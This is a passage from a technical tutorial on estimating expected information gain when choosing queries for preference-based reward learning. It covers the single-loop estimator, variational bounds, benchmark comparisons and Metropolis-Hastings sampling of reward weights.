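For an immediate offer of £70, both NMC and the single-loop estimator converged at the predicted rates. The reference value came from one single-loop run with 10 billion samples. Each method then estimated the EIG for every immediate offer from £1 to £100, using 10,000 samples per question, and repeated the whole curve ten times. The NMC curves varied far more between runs than the single-loop curves, which would make it harder to find the offer with the highest EIG.

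*Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*, the later review by Rainforth and colleagues, calls the estimator "Rao-Blackwellized", meaning that it replaces a random quantity with its exact conditional average. NMC has noise from both the parameters it draws and the answers it simulates. Summing over the answers removes the second source.

### A small downward bias

The average of the conditional entropies is an ordinary mean, so it is unbiased. The bias comes from the entropy of $\hat p$. For a two-way comparison, let $p$ be the true marginal probability of $A$ and $p_\theta$ its probability under parameters $\theta$. With independent samples, $\hat p$ has mean $p$ and variance $\mathrm{Var}(p_\theta)/M$. The second derivative of the binary entropy $h$ is $-1/(p(1-p))$ in nats, so expanding $h$ around $p$ gives

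$$\mathbb{E}[h(\hat p)] \approx h(p) - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(p_\theta)}{2M\,p(1-p)}.$$

The estimate is therefore too low on average. The leading bias of NMC with $M$ inner samples has the same size and the opposite sign.

The same expansion approximates the EIG itself. When the samples' predictions vary only a little around $p$,

$$\mathrm{EIG}(q) = h(p) - \mathbb{E}_\theta[h(p_\theta)] \approx \frac{\mathrm{Var}(p_\theta)}{2\,p(1-p)}.$$

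The bias is this quantity divided by $M$, so the estimator in effect multiplies the EIG by roughly $1 - 1/M$. If this factor is the same for every candidate, the ranking does not change.

The approximation holds up well even with five samples and strongly conflicting predictions. In the example with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, five samples can split in three ways:

| Split of the five samples | Chance of the split | $\hat p$ for the majority's answer | Estimated EIG (bits) |
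|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 2 | 62.5% | 0.58 | 0.513 |
| 4 and 1 | 31.25% | 0.74 | 0.358 |
| 5 and 0 | 6.25% | 0.90 | 0 |

The average estimate is 0.432 bits, 19% below the true value of 0.531. The factor $1 - 1/5$ predicts a shortfall of 20%. In practice, $M$ may be no larger than five, because training a separate neural reward model for each sample is slow.

The factor is less accurate when a small part of the posterior makes very different predictions from the rest. Suppose 99% of the posterior gives $A$ a probability of 0.99 and the remaining 1% gives it 0.01. The EIG is about 0.06 bits, and the leading bias is about $6/M$ of the EIG instead of $1/M$. Such a query looks less informative than it is, because 100 samples have a 37% chance of including none from that 1%.

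Even then the bias is small in absolute terms. Its leading term is at most $1/(2M)$ nats for a comparison, as with NMC. With 100 samples that is 0.007 bits, so bias alone can reverse the ranking of two comparisons only if their EIGs differ by less than that.

### Sampling noise can reorder queries

Random variation in the samples does more damage. Add a second candidate to the example, on which 80% of the posterior gives $A$ a probability of 0.9 and 20% gives it 0.1. Its EIG is 0.358 bits, so the first query, at 0.531 bits, is clearly better. With five samples, the average estimates are 0.432 and 0.280 bits, which are in the right order and shrunk by similar factors. In a single draw, however, the worse query gets the higher estimate 12% of the time, and the two tie 31% of the time. (These figures assume that the two queries divide the posterior independently.)

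To leading order, the variance of the estimate is $1/M$ times the variance, across the posterior, of

$$\sum_y p(y\mid\theta,q)\log\frac{p(y\mid\theta,q)}{p(y\mid q,D)}.$$

For the 80/20 query, this sum is 0.12 bits under the majority's parameters and 1.32 bits under the minority's. The estimate therefore depends heavily on how many minority parameters the set contains. The sum has a standard deviation of 0.48 bits, so with 100 samples the standard error is 0.048 bits, more than ten times the bias of 0.004 bits. With 1,000 samples, the standard error is 0.015 bits. NMC with 1,000 simulated answers would have a standard error of 0.029 bits on the same query even if its inner averages were exact.

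The 50/50 query is unusually easy. The sum is 0.531 bits under both sets of parameters, so the leading noise vanishes.

Reusing the same samples for all candidates makes the ranking more reliable. If two queries divide the posterior in almost the same way, an unlucky set of samples shifts both estimates together, and most of the error cancels when they are compared. The errors don't cancel this way for queries that divide the posterior differently, so separating the 80/20 query from an unrelated one whose EIG differs by 0.01 bits would take roughly 10,000 samples. That much precision is rarely worth the computation, because the learner would lose only 0.01 bits by asking the second-best question.

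### A lower bound that cannot exceed log M

The downward bias also holds without the approximation. Entropy is concave, so by Jensen's inequality the average of $h(\hat p)$ never exceeds $h(p)$. The estimator is therefore a lower bound on the EIG in expectation, for any $M$ and any number of answers, although an individual estimate can still be too high.

With independent samples, its expectation also equals a bound that Foster, Jankowiak and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified Stochastic Gradient Approach to Designing Bayesian-Optimal Experiments*, derived for a different purpose. They draw parameters $\theta_0$, simulate an answer $y$ from them, and compare $\theta_0$ with $L$ further draws, the contrastive samples:

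$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p(y\mid\theta_0,q)}{\frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{\ell=0}^{L}p(y\mid\theta_\ell,q)}\right] \le \mathrm{EIG}(q).$$

In the single-loop estimator, each $\theta_m$ serves in turn as $\theta_0$, with the other $M-1$ samples as its contrastive samples. Summing over $y$ with weights $p(y\mid\theta_m,q)$ gives the exact average over the possible answers given $\theta_m$. The two expectations are therefore equal when $L = M-1$. Foster and colleagues prove that, as $L$ grows, the bound never decreases and converges to the EIG.

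The direction of the bias depends on whether the average in the denominator includes the parameters that produced the answer. NMC leaves them out, so its denominator can come close to zero. The single-loop estimator includes them, so its denominator is at least $1/M$ of the numerator. Each log ratio is therefore at most $\log M$, and so is the estimate.

This ceiling matters mainly when a query can yield many bits. A single comparison yields at most one bit, and two samples are enough to allow an estimate that high. Twenty comparisons asked together could yield up to 20 bits, but 1,000 samples cannot give an estimate above 10. An estimate of 15 bits would need at least 32,768 samples.

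### When the list of answers grows

The number of answers need not be tiny. In an epidemic model where the data are how many of ten people are infected at each of two times, Foster and colleagues sum over all 66 outcomes. *Bayesian Active Learning for Discrete Latent Variable Models* handles real-valued answers by dividing their range into bins and summing over the bins. The coffee robot could do the same with a slider by recording whole points, which gives 101 answers.

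More possible answers increase both the computation and the bias. The upper bound on the leading bias term rises from $1/(2M)$ nats with two answers to $(C-1)/(2M)$ nats with $C$ answers. The term reaches this bound when every parameter sample predicts its answer with certainty.

| Query | Possible answers | Samples that keep the worst-case leading bias to 0.01 nats |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | 2 | 50 |
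| Comparison with "About Equal" | 3 | 100 |
| Choice of the best of six trajectories | 6 | 250 |
| Slider with whole points from 0 to 100 | 101 | 5,000 |
| Full ranking of six trajectories | 720 | about 36,000 |
| Batch of 20 comparisons | 1,048,576 | about 52 million |

A full ranking of $K$ items has $K!$ possible answers, which is 24 for four items and more than 3.6 million for ten. Some learning problems call for long rankings. *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings* (Myers, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021) studies how to learn from several people with different reward functions when the system does not know who gave which answer. Pairwise comparisons cannot always separate such a mixture. The paper's sufficient condition for recovering two reward functions requires rankings of at least six items.

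They simulate one ranking from each of $N$ parameter samples using the Plackett-Luce model, which applies the Bradley-Terry idea repeatedly as the person picks a favourite, then a favourite among the rest, and so on. They average each ranking's probability over the same $N$ samples, including the one that produced it, so the estimate is again a lower bound in expectation and cannot exceed $\log N$.

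Simulating answers in this way takes $N^2$ probability evaluations per query, while listing all the possible answers takes $N$ times the number of answers, so listing takes fewer evaluations when there are fewer answers than samples. With 1,000 samples, this is true for rankings of six items, which have 720 possible orders, but not for rankings of seven, which have 5,040.

A batch of $n$ comparisons has $2^n$ answer patterns. *BatchBALD* (Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal, 2019) addresses the same growth in image classification, where $n$ images with $c$ possible labels have $c^n$ patterns. The conditional entropy is still easy to compute, because the answers are independent given the parameters and so their entropies add. The unconditional entropy of the whole pattern is not a sum of this kind. As the batch is built, the method stores the probability of every pattern so far under every parameter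 sample, then uses a single matrix product to extend all the patterns by one image.

Kirsch and colleagues use the full list of patterns or 10,000 simulated ones, whichever is faster. In practice they list the patterns for about the first four images and simulate after that. With ten labels, four images have 10,000 patterns. Comparisons have only two answers each, so a list of at most 10,000 patterns could cover 13 comparisons. The researchers name noise in the simulated entropies as a limitation and suggest it may be why performance dropped slightly for batches of 40.

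Free-text replies are too numerous to enumerate. Even ten-word replies from a vocabulary of 10,000 words have $10^{40}$ possible forms, so a program has to simulate replies or fit an approximation to their distribution.

A nested average can still be needed when the person has only two or three possible answers. This happens when the robot does not know $\delta$, the smallest difference the person perceives, and wants to learn only the reward weights. The objective that Bıyık and colleagues derive for this case requires drawing a new set of $M$ weight vectors for each sampled $\delta$, with that $\delta$ held fixed. Their alternative, which takes less computation, adds $\delta$ to the parameters being learned. This restores the single loop but may use some questions to learn about $\delta$ instead of the weights. In simulations with $\delta$ between 0 and 2, this version learned more slowly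 than one given $\delta$, but faster than one that made the person choose between the two options.

### The posterior remains intractable

The single-loop estimator solves the problem of computing the marginal answer probability, but not the problem of sampling from an intractable reward posterior. Every formula above assumes we already have those samples. If the true posterior is split 80/20 over a query but an approximation splits it 50/50, the estimate converges to 0.531 bits instead of 0.358.

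For a linear reward with a few features, MCMC can supply the samples. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) uses the same two-answer sum for neural reward models, whose many parameters make sampling much harder. According to the paper, this difficulty confined earlier work with the formula to low-dimensional rewards such as linear ones. Once the samples exist, the sum over answers is the same for both kinds of reward.

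## Variational lower and upper bounds on the information gain

Nested Monte Carlo (NMC) computes a new inner average for every simulated answer, even when two answers are nearly the same. If the person moves the slider to 61 in one simulation and to 62 in the next, the two averages should be close, but NMC computes the second from scratch. Variational methods instead fit one function that covers all the answers and put its values into the formula for the EIG. Depending on the function, the result is a bound that lies below or above the EIG on average, and one bound of each kind brackets the true value. These methods are often needed for sliders, batches of questions and annotators with unknown habits, but not for a single comparison with two possible answers.

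### One function for all the answers

Foster, Jankowiak and colleagues (2019) applied this approach to choosing experiments in *Variational Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design*. The program draws many parameter samples from the current reward posterior and simulates an answer from each. It uses some of these parameter-answer pairs to fit an approximation to an unknown distribution by gradient steps. It then averages a log ratio over fresh pairs, using the approximation in place of the unknown distribution.

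With $K$ gradient steps and $N$ fresh pairs, the computation is proportional to $K + N$, while NMC needs about $N \times M$ evaluations. If $K$, $N$ and $M$ are each a thousand, that is a few thousand evaluations instead of a million. If $K$ and $N$ grow together, the root mean squared error falls as $T^{-1/2}$ in the total computation $T$, compared with $T^{-1/3}$ for NMC.

However, the estimate converges at this faster rate to the best value the fitted family can reach, which may not be the EIG. If the true distribution has two peaks and the family contains only Gaussians, more computation will not remove the error. The proof of the rate also assumes a strongly convex training problem, which neural networks do not have. In a test with 5,000 gradient steps and samples to allocate, Foster and colleagues (2019) got the lowest error by using between half and nine tenths of them for fitting.

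In the formulas below, $p(\theta)$ is the current reward posterior, and the notation omits the query and past data. The fitted function $g(\theta \mid y)$ approximates the distribution of the parameters after answer $y$, and $f(y)$ approximates the marginal probability of that answer.

### A lower bound from an approximate posterior

The parameter-entropy form of the EIG contains $p(\theta \mid y)$, the posterior after each possible answer. Replacing it with $g$ gives

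$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta,y}\left[\log\frac{g(\theta\mid y)}{p(\theta)}\right] \le \mathrm{EIG}.$$

To see why this is a lower bound, subtract it from the EIG. The $p(\theta)$ terms cancel and leave

$$\mathbb{E}_{y}\,\mathbb{E}_{\theta\mid y}\left[\log\frac{p(\theta\mid y)}{g(\theta\mid y)}\right].$$

The gap between the bound and the true information gain is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the true posterior to the fitted posterior $g$, averaged over answers. KL divergence measures mismatch between two distributions. It is never negative and is zero only when they are the same, so the bound is exact only if $g$ is right for essentially every answer. Barber and Agakov used the bound in 2003 to measure information sent through noisy channels.

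In the slider example, the person's position varies by 1 point around an underlying position that could be anywhere from 0 to 100, and the EIG is about 3.2 nats. After an answer $y$ away from the ends, the exact posterior is a Gaussian centred on $y$ with standard deviation 1. If $g$ is centred correctly but has standard deviation 2, the bound is 0.32 nats too low. With standard deviation 0.5, it is 0.81 nats too low, so a $g$ that is too narrow loosens the bound more than one that is too wide by the same factor.

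Maximising the bound over $g$ is ordinary supervised learning: a network receives a simulated answer, predicts the parameters that produced it, and is scored by the log probability it gave them. Standard variational inference minimises the reverse divergence, which averages over $g$ instead of the true posterior. Foster and colleagues (2019) warn against using that here. They fitted a single Gaussian to a mixture of two, and when the distance between the peaks passed about 3.18, the reverse fit suddenly dropped one peak. Such an error can affect one query but not a similar one, and errors of this kind are the most likely to change the ranking.

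The posterior bound requires simulated answers and the density $p(\theta)$, but not the probability of an answer. As with Laplace-based importance sampling, a missing constant in $p(\theta)$ does not change the ranking of queries.

### An upper bound from an approximate marginal

The other form of the EIG contains the marginal answer probability. Replacing that with $f$ gives

$$\mathrm{EIG} \le \mathbb{E}_{\theta,y}\left[\log\frac{p(y\mid\theta)}{f(y)}\right].$$

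The same subtraction shows that the excess is the KL divergence from $p(y)$ to $f(y)$, so the program now minimises the bound, which is exact only when $f$ is the true marginal. For the slider, the true marginal is nearly uniform from 0 to 100. If $f$ is a Gaussian with the same mean and variance, the bound is 0.18 nats too high. NMC has about the same bias with 80 inner samples, but drawing more inner samples reduces it.

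For a comparison, $f$ is a single number, the probability of answer $A$. On the query where 80% of the posterior gives $A$ a probability of 0.9 and 20% gives it 0.1, the EIG is 0.358 bits. If $f$ is 0.5, the bound is 0.531 bits. The bound falls as $f$ moves towards the true marginal, 0.74, where it equals the EIG. The best $f$ is the average prediction, so finding it takes no gradient steps.

This also explains why the single-loop estimator is too low on average. It is the marginal bound with $f$ chosen to minimise the bound on the same parameter samples used to evaluate it. The minimum over a finite sample is, on average, lower than the true minimum, so the upper bound becomes a lower one. The posterior bound, normally a lower bound, can be too high if a flexible $g$ overfits its training pairs. Both bounds are guaranteed only if the final average uses fresh samples.

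Which bound is easier to fit depends mostly on the dimensions of the answers and the parameters. A slider answer is one number, while a scoring layer on a language model has thousands of weights, so the marginal distribution of answers is easier to approximate than the posterior over weights. The posterior is easier when there are many answers and few parameters. In a problem with ten measurements and two parameters, Foster and colleagues (2019) found the posterior bound clearly more accurate.

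A program that picks the query with the highest upper bound favours queries for which $f$ fits badly, since a bad fit raises the bound. If it uses a lower bound instead, it can pass over an informative query because $g$ fits that query's posterior badly. Lower bounds are more convenient for gradient search over queries, because the program maximises over both the query and the fitted function.

### Using the fitted posterior as a proposal

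Variational NMC removes the remaining bias by drawing inner samples from $g$ and correcting for the mismatch:

$$\mathrm{EIG} \le \mathbb{E}\left[\log p(y\mid\theta_0) - \log\frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\frac{p(\theta_\ell)\,p(y\mid\theta_\ell)}{g(\theta_\ell\mid y)}\right], \qquad \theta_\ell \sim g(\theta\mid y).$$

Here $\theta_0$ produced the answer $y$. Like the Laplace-based version of NMC, this method uses importance sampling, but it trains one network for all answers instead of fitting a new Gaussian for each one.

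As with NMC, the logarithm makes the estimate too high on average. The bound never rises as $L$ grows, and it converges to the EIG even if the proposal $g$ is imperfect, provided the ratio inside the sum stays bounded. A proposal with much thinner tails than the true posterior can violate that condition. If $g$ equals the true posterior, every term in the sum equals $p(y)$, and one inner sample is enough.

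One can train $g$ with few inner samples and then use many more for the final estimate. The error falls at the fast rate during training, and the extra samples then remove the remaining bias at the slower NMC rate.

Foster and colleagues (2020) turned this into a lower bound, called adaptive contrastive estimation (ACE), by adding $\theta_0$ to the inner sum and dividing by $L+1$. As in the single-loop estimator, including the parameters that produced the answer keeps the average from falling towards zero. Like variational NMC, ACE is exact if $g$ is perfect or the number of samples is infinite.

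If the density $p(\theta)$ is unnormalized, the posterior bound, variational NMC and ACE all shift by the same amount, so they can still be paired as lower and upper bounds. The marginal bound does not shift, so it should not be paired with any of them unless the normalizing constant is known.

### Bracketing the truth with contrastive samples

The simplest pair of bounds fits nothing. For a single answer, the lower one is the contrastive bound that the single-loop estimator matches in expectation, and the upper one is the expected value of NMC. Foster, Ivanova and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Adaptive Design*, extended the pair from one answer to a whole sequence of queries and answers. Write $h$ for the sequence, whose probability $p(h\mid\theta)$ is the product of the probabilities of its answers. Then

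$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p(h\mid\theta_0)}{\frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{\ell=0}^{L}p(h\mid\theta_\ell)}\right] \le \mathrm{EIG} \le \mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p(h\mid\theta_0)}{\frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}p(h\mid\theta_\ell)}\right].$$

The left side is sequential prior contrastive estimation (sPCE), and the right side is sequential NMC (sNMC). They differ only in whether the denominator includes $\theta_0$, the parameters that produced the answers.

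Suppose we shuffle $\theta_0$ among the $L$ contrastive samples. The left side is exactly the information the answers provide about which item in the shuffled list produced them. The answers cannot provide more information about a position in the list than about the parameters themselves, so the left side cannot exceed the EIG. The right side is too high for the same reason NMC is.

Both bounds converge to the EIG at rate $1/L$. Expanding the logarithm, as for NMC, shows that their leading errors are equal in size and opposite in sign, so for large $L$ the midpoint is more accurate than either bound. In the slider example each error is about $14/L$ nats, so with 1,000 contrastive samples the bounds are about 3.17 and 3.20 nats.

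*TESTBED* (Kerrigan, Hedman and colleagues, 2026) used the lower and upper bounds to compare methods for designing experiments on eight tasks, with a billion contrastive samples per estimate. For one set of 20 choices between money now and money later, both bounds came to 4.811 nats. For a harder task, locating two hidden signal sources from 30 measurements, the bounds for the best method were 18.6 and 20.0 nats, leaving an uncertainty of more than a nat that an upper bound alone would not have shown.

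If the lower bound on one query's information gain exceeds the upper bound on another's by more than the sampling noise, the program can drop the second query without refining either estimate. However, the bounds only account for errors in the integral, not errors in the reward posterior.

### Critics for models without answer probabilities

A further family of bounds trains a function $T(\theta, y)$, called a critic, to give high scores to parameters and answers that belong together. The Donsker-Varadhan bound is

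$$\mathrm{EIG} \ge \mathbb{E}_{\theta,y}[T(\theta,y)] - \log \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\,\mathbb{E}_{y}\big[e^{T(\theta,y)}\big],$$

where the second term pairs parameters with answers that other parameters produced. The best critic is $\log\,[p(y\mid\theta)/p(y)]$, up to a constant.

The inequality holds for exact averages, but a program has to estimate the average inside the logarithm from samples. *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (Poole, Ozair and colleagues, 2019) notes that the resulting estimate is neither a lower nor an upper bound. A variant by Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan restores the lower bound by replacing the logarithm with a linear function, but its estimates have high variance. InfoNCE, a bound from representation learning, compares each correct pair with the others in a batch of $K$. Its variance is much lower, but it cannot exceed $\log K$. Poole and colleagues also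 interpolate between these two bounds, using a setting $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. The interpolated bound cannot exceed $\log(K/\alpha)$. Lowering $\alpha$ raises this limit but also increases the variance.

Both training and the final estimate can fail. *ML-PWS* (2025) notes that the noisy normalising term is part of the training objective, so its variance also enters the gradients. Training becomes unstable when the data are high-dimensional and there are too few samples.

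Preference learning rarely needs a trained critic. The best critic for InfoNCE is $\log p(y\mid\theta)$ plus any function of $y$, and the Bradley-Terry model gives a formula for $\log p(y\mid\theta)$. With this critic, InfoNCE becomes the same kind of contrastive bound as sPCE.

| Bound | Direction | Needs answer probabilities | Exact when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior (Barber-Agakov) | Lower | No | The fitted posterior is right for every answer |
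| Marginal | Upper | Yes | The fitted marginal is right |
| Variational NMC | Upper | Yes | The fitted posterior is right, or $L \to \infty$ |
| ACE | Lower | Yes | The fitted posterior is right, or $L \to \infty$ |
| sPCE | Lower | Yes | $L \to \infty$ |
| sNMC | Upper | Yes | $L \to \infty$ |
| Donsker-Varadhan | Lower, until a program estimates the logarithm | No | The critic is optimal |

### The 2019 accuracy benchmark

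Foster and colleagues (2019) compared the estimators on four tasks, one of which they called "preference". The answer in that task is a position on a continuous scale rather than a choice between two options, so it is much closer to the coffee robot's slider than to its comparisons. The learner wants to find the point at which a person is indifferent to an offer. The prior for this point is a Gaussian with mean −20 and standard deviation 20. The response to an offer $d$ depends on the distance from $d$ to the indifference point, with noise of standard deviation $1 + |d|$. A logistic curve maps the response to the range from 0 to 1, and any value too close to an end is recorded as a fixed cutoff.

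Each estimator had ten seconds of computation. The table shows results from five runs, averaged over a grid of offers, and the squared bias in a second task with ten Gaussian measurements and two parameters.

| Estimator | Preference task, squared bias | Preference task, variance | Gaussian task, squared bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal bound | 0.0011 | 0.0020 | 0.075 |
| Variational NMC | 0.0042 | 0.0090 | 0.0034 |
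| Posterior bound | 0.043 | 0.0085 | 0.013 |
| NMC | 0.076 | 0.084 | 4.7 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.084 | 0.097 | 0.00019 |
| Donsker-Varadhan | 0.092 | 0.0081 | 4.3 |

In the preference task, the marginal bound had a typical bias of about 0.03 nats, compared with 0.28 for NMC. The variance of NMC was also about 40 times as large.

The marginal bound suits this task unusually well. The sum of a Gaussian indifference point and Gaussian noise is Gaussian before the logistic function is applied, so the fitted family contains the true marginal and only two parameters need to be learned. The reference values came from running the same method to convergence, which is legitimate here because the method is exact for this model. A neural reward model would rarely give such a simple marginal.

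The posterior bound used a Gaussian to approximate the posterior over the indifference point. The true posterior is lopsided after an answer at the end of the scale, because such an answer shows only that the point lies beyond a threshold. The Laplace approximation also uses a Gaussian, but it did worse. It takes the Gaussian's shape from the curvature at the posterior's peak, whereas the posterior bound fits the whole distribution. In an epidemic model with a single unknown infection rate, the two methods again used the same family of distributions, and the Laplace approximation's errors were about 30% larger than the posterior bound's.

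The ranking is completely different on the Gaussian task, where the Laplace approximation is exact and ranks first. Variational NMC is the only method in the table that comes close to the best on both tasks, because its extra samples correct for an imperfect variational fit.

### What the ceiling does to a training objective

In the guessing game, identifying one item on a list of $L+1$ provides at most $\log(L+1)$ nats of information, so sPCE cannot exceed that value. The single-loop estimator has the same kind of ceiling. This does not matter for one comparison, which provides at most 1 bit, but for twenty comparisons planned together, the ceiling reaches the full 20 bits only when $L$ is at least 1,048,575.

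Real sequences of binary answers carry less information. In the experiments by Kerrigan and colleagues, the best method gained 4.8 nats, or 6.9 bits, from 20 choices about money. The ceiling on sPCE reaches 4.8 nats with only about 120 contrastive samples, though an accurate estimate needs more. Graded answers carry far more information. Ten slider comparisons between baskets of goods gave about 16 nats, and sPCE can reach that value only with about 9 million contrastive samples.

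The ceiling does the most harm when sPCE is the objective for training a policy, a neural network that uses the answers so far to choose each query. *Deep Adaptive Design* trains its policy this way before the first question. In *TESTBED*, training with $L = 2{,}000$ put the ceiling near 7.6 nats. On the task with two hidden sources, the policies came close to the ceiling within the first hour of a 12-hour run, and after that a better policy could barely raise the objective.

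Further runs on that task varied $L$, with three hours of training for each setting. Every trained policy was evaluated with a billion contrastive samples, so the measured gain could far exceed the ceiling that applied in training.

| $L$ in training | Ceiling (nats) | Gradient steps | Information gain of the trained policy, lower bound (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 5.5 | 28,356 | 12.6 |
| 512 | 6.2 | 28,778 | 12.9 |
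| 1,024 | 6.9 | 27,448 | 13.7 |
| 2,048 | 7.6 | 24,955 | 14.0 |
| 4,096 | 8.3 | 20,571 | 14.6 |
| 8,192 | 9.0 | 15,370 | 14.5 |
| 16,384 | 9.7 | 10,217 | 14.6 |

The smallest $L$ gave a gain about 2 nats lower than values of 4,096 or more. The largest $L$ completed only half as many steps as 4,096, with no measurable loss. Policies still learned a great deal from a nearly saturated objective, since even $L = 256$ led to a gain more than twice the objective's maximum at that $L$. The task was locating signal sources, not learning preferences, so the best $L$ for questions to people may differ.

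A comparison of two training objectives for the same policy network gives more direct evidence about preferences. The objectives were sPCE with $L = 2{,}000$ and the posterior bound, which does not have sPCE's ceiling. On the money choices, where the information gain was well below the ceiling, training with sPCE gave 4.8 nats and training with the posterior bound gave 4.6. On the baskets of goods, sPCE gave 12.6 nats, with wide variation between runs, and the posterior bound gave 14.3. This pattern is what we would expect if the ceiling limited sPCE, although two tasks cannot rule out other causes.

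The posterior bound depends on a suitable family of distributions. Discount rates in the money task cannot be negative, and fitting the distribution on a logarithmic scale, which excludes negative rates, raised the gain of the trained policy from 4.33 to 4.56 nats. A worse failure can occur when the parameters have to sum to one, as the weights on the three goods do. A distribution fitted in the full space can concentrate ever more tightly around the allowed surface, so its density grows without limit and the lower bound becomes meaningless. Kerrigan and colleagues avoid this by fitting unconstrained coordinates and mapping them onto the allowed values. A robot whose reward weights are normalised needs the same precaution.

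No method was best on every task. The policy trained with sPCE did best on the money choices. On the baskets, the best policy was trained to minimize squared error in predicting the logarithms of the parameters, without estimating the EIG. On two of the pendulum tasks, a sequence of actions fixed in advance did at least as well as any adaptive policy.

### When a bound is worth fitting for preferences

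If fitting a variational bound takes ten seconds per candidate query, scoring 1,000 queries takes nearly three hours, while the single-loop estimator scores 1,000 comparisons with a million fast evaluations. A network that takes the query as an input could share training across candidates, but it would fit some queries better than others. Variational bounds aren't worth the extra work for a two-way comparison, with or without an "About Equal" button.

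The marginal bound most clearly suits ratings on a continuous scale. Each rating is a single number, however large the reward model is, and the program can check the fitted density against simulated ratings. People often push a slider all the way to one end, so the variational family needs a separate probability for each end as well as a smooth density between them.

Long lists of items have too many possible rankings to enumerate, but $f$ can be any distribution over rankings whose probabilities are easy to compute. A Plackett-Luce model is a natural start because it needs only one fitted score per item. The posterior average of many Plackett-Luce models is generally not a Plackett-Luce model, so this upper bound would stay above the true information gain even with the best scores. Using a mixture of several Plackett-Luce models would reduce the gap.

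A batch of comparisons counts as one large query whose answer is the full set of choices. With 20 comparisons and a few reward weights, the parameters have fewer dimensions than the answer, which favours the posterior bound. Contrastive bounds also work if $L$ is large enough for the amount of information in the batch.

The posterior bound is useful for free text because it requires only simulated replies. A network can read each reply and output a distribution over reward parameters. If the network ignores part of the reply, the bound becomes looser but remains valid. The simulated replies have to resemble those of real people, though, since the bound measures the information in the simulated replies. Neither the 2019 benchmark nor *TESTBED* includes rankings or free text, so the support for using the bound with either is mathematical rather than experimental.

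Suppose one person uses the whole slider, another stays near the middle, and the learner wants to know only the values they share. The probability of an answer given those values is an average over the annotators' unknown traits, so even the numerator of the log ratio has no formula. Foster and colleagues (2019) approximate this probability with a second fitted function, $\ell(y\mid\theta)$, and estimate the EIG as the average of $\log\,[\ell(y\mid\theta)/f(y)]$. This estimate is not a bound in general, because errors in $\ell$ lower it and errors in $f$ raise it. But its error is at most the sum of the two average KL divergences, so better fits lower the maximum error.

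A live experiment on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, used this method. Participants compared pairs of cartoon faces that differed in mouth and eyebrows, and the system had 30 seconds to update its model and choose the next of 36 possible pairs. Each run had eight participants, who answered ten questions each. Over ten runs, the system's questions left less uncertainty about the effects common to all participants than random questions did.

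With only two possible answers, the method is simpler and its estimate is again a guaranteed bound. The program trains a classifier $\ell$ on simulated people with varied traits to predict the choice from the shared reward weights. It then sets $f(A)$ to the posterior average of $\ell(A\mid\theta)$ instead of fitting it separately. If this average is exact, the estimate is a lower bound on the EIG even if the classifier is imperfect.

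## Sampling reward weights with MCMC and particles

Every EIG estimator described so far starts from samples of the reward posterior. In robotics, researchers usually draw them with Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), most often the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, which takes a random walk through the space of reward weights. Another method needs less computation because it keeps the old samples, called particles, and reweights them after each answer, but informative answers soon concentrate most of the weight on a few particles. Both methods suit linear rewards with a handful of features, where the posterior usually has a single peak.

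### Weights in a ball

The standard setting is a linear reward like the coffee robot's. With $\phi(A)$ for the features of trajectory $A$, its reward is $\theta\cdot\phi(A)$, and the Bradley-Terry model becomes

$$P(A \succ B \mid \theta) = \sigma(\theta\cdot\psi), \qquad \psi = \phi(A) - \phi(B), \qquad \|\theta\| \le 1.$$

Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, limit the length of $\theta$ to 1 because multiplying all the weights by the same positive number does not change which trajectory is better. But larger weights make the model expect the person to pick the better trajectory more reliably. If $\psi$ has length 3, no allowed weights produce a reward gap above 3, so the model never gives either trajectory more than about a 95% chance. The limit is therefore also an assumption about noise, and its effect depends on the scale of the features.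 Bıyık and colleagues scale each feature to have unit variance when the robot acts at random.

### One round of questions

Before the first question, the coffee robot typically considers all weights in the ball equally likely. Each round then has four steps:

1. Run Metropolis-Hastings on the prior times the likelihood of all answers so far, and keep about 100 weight vectors.
2. Estimate the EIG of every candidate pair with the single-loop formula.
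3. Show the person the pair with the highest estimate.
4. Add the answer to the data and return to step 1.

Bıyık and colleagues used 100 weight vectors and a fixed pool of 500,000 pairs, so each round required computing 50 million answer probabilities. Bıyık and Sadigh used 1,000 weight vectors with a pool of the same size.

Metropolis-Hastings starts from some weight vector $\theta$ and proposes a new one, $\theta'$, by adding a small random vector. It accepts the proposal with probability

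$$\min\left(1,\; \frac{p(\theta')\prod_i P(y_i\mid q_i,\theta')}{p(\theta)\prod_i P(y_i\mid q_i,\theta)}\right).$$

If the program rejects the proposal, it stays at $\theta$ and records $\theta$ again. The posterior's unknown normalising constant appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the acceptance ratio, so it cancels. A proposal outside the ball has prior probability zero, so the program always rejects it.

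Suppose the person has answered one question, preferring $A$ to $B$, and the current weights give the two trajectories equal rewards, so the answer has a probability of 0.5. If the proposed weights make $A$'s reward higher than $B$'s by 1, the probability rises to 0.73 and the program accepts them. If they make it lower by 1, the probability falls to 0.27 and the program accepts them with probability 0.27/0.5, or 54%. The walk therefore spends more time among weights that make the answer more likely, but it still visits the others.

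The rule works because, once the position of the walk follows the posterior, moves from $\theta$ to $\theta'$ occur at a rate proportional to the smaller of the two posterior densities. Moves from $\theta'$ to $\theta$ occur at the same rate, so further steps leave the distribution unchanged.

With tiny random steps, the program accepts nearly every proposal but hardly moves, and with large ones it rejects nearly every proposal. Adaptive Metropolis, which Bıyık and Sadigh use, adjusts the proposals to the spread of the samples drawn so far.

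Bıyık and Sadigh also speed up sampling by replacing the logistic curve with $\min(1, e^{\theta\cdot\psi})$ when the person chooses $A$. This function gives the same value to all weights that favour $A$, whether slightly or strongly. It is twice the logistic value when the rewards are equal and close to it when they differ greatly. The walk therefore converges to a somewhat different posterior, and running it longer does not remove the difference.

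### Burn-in, correlation and thinning

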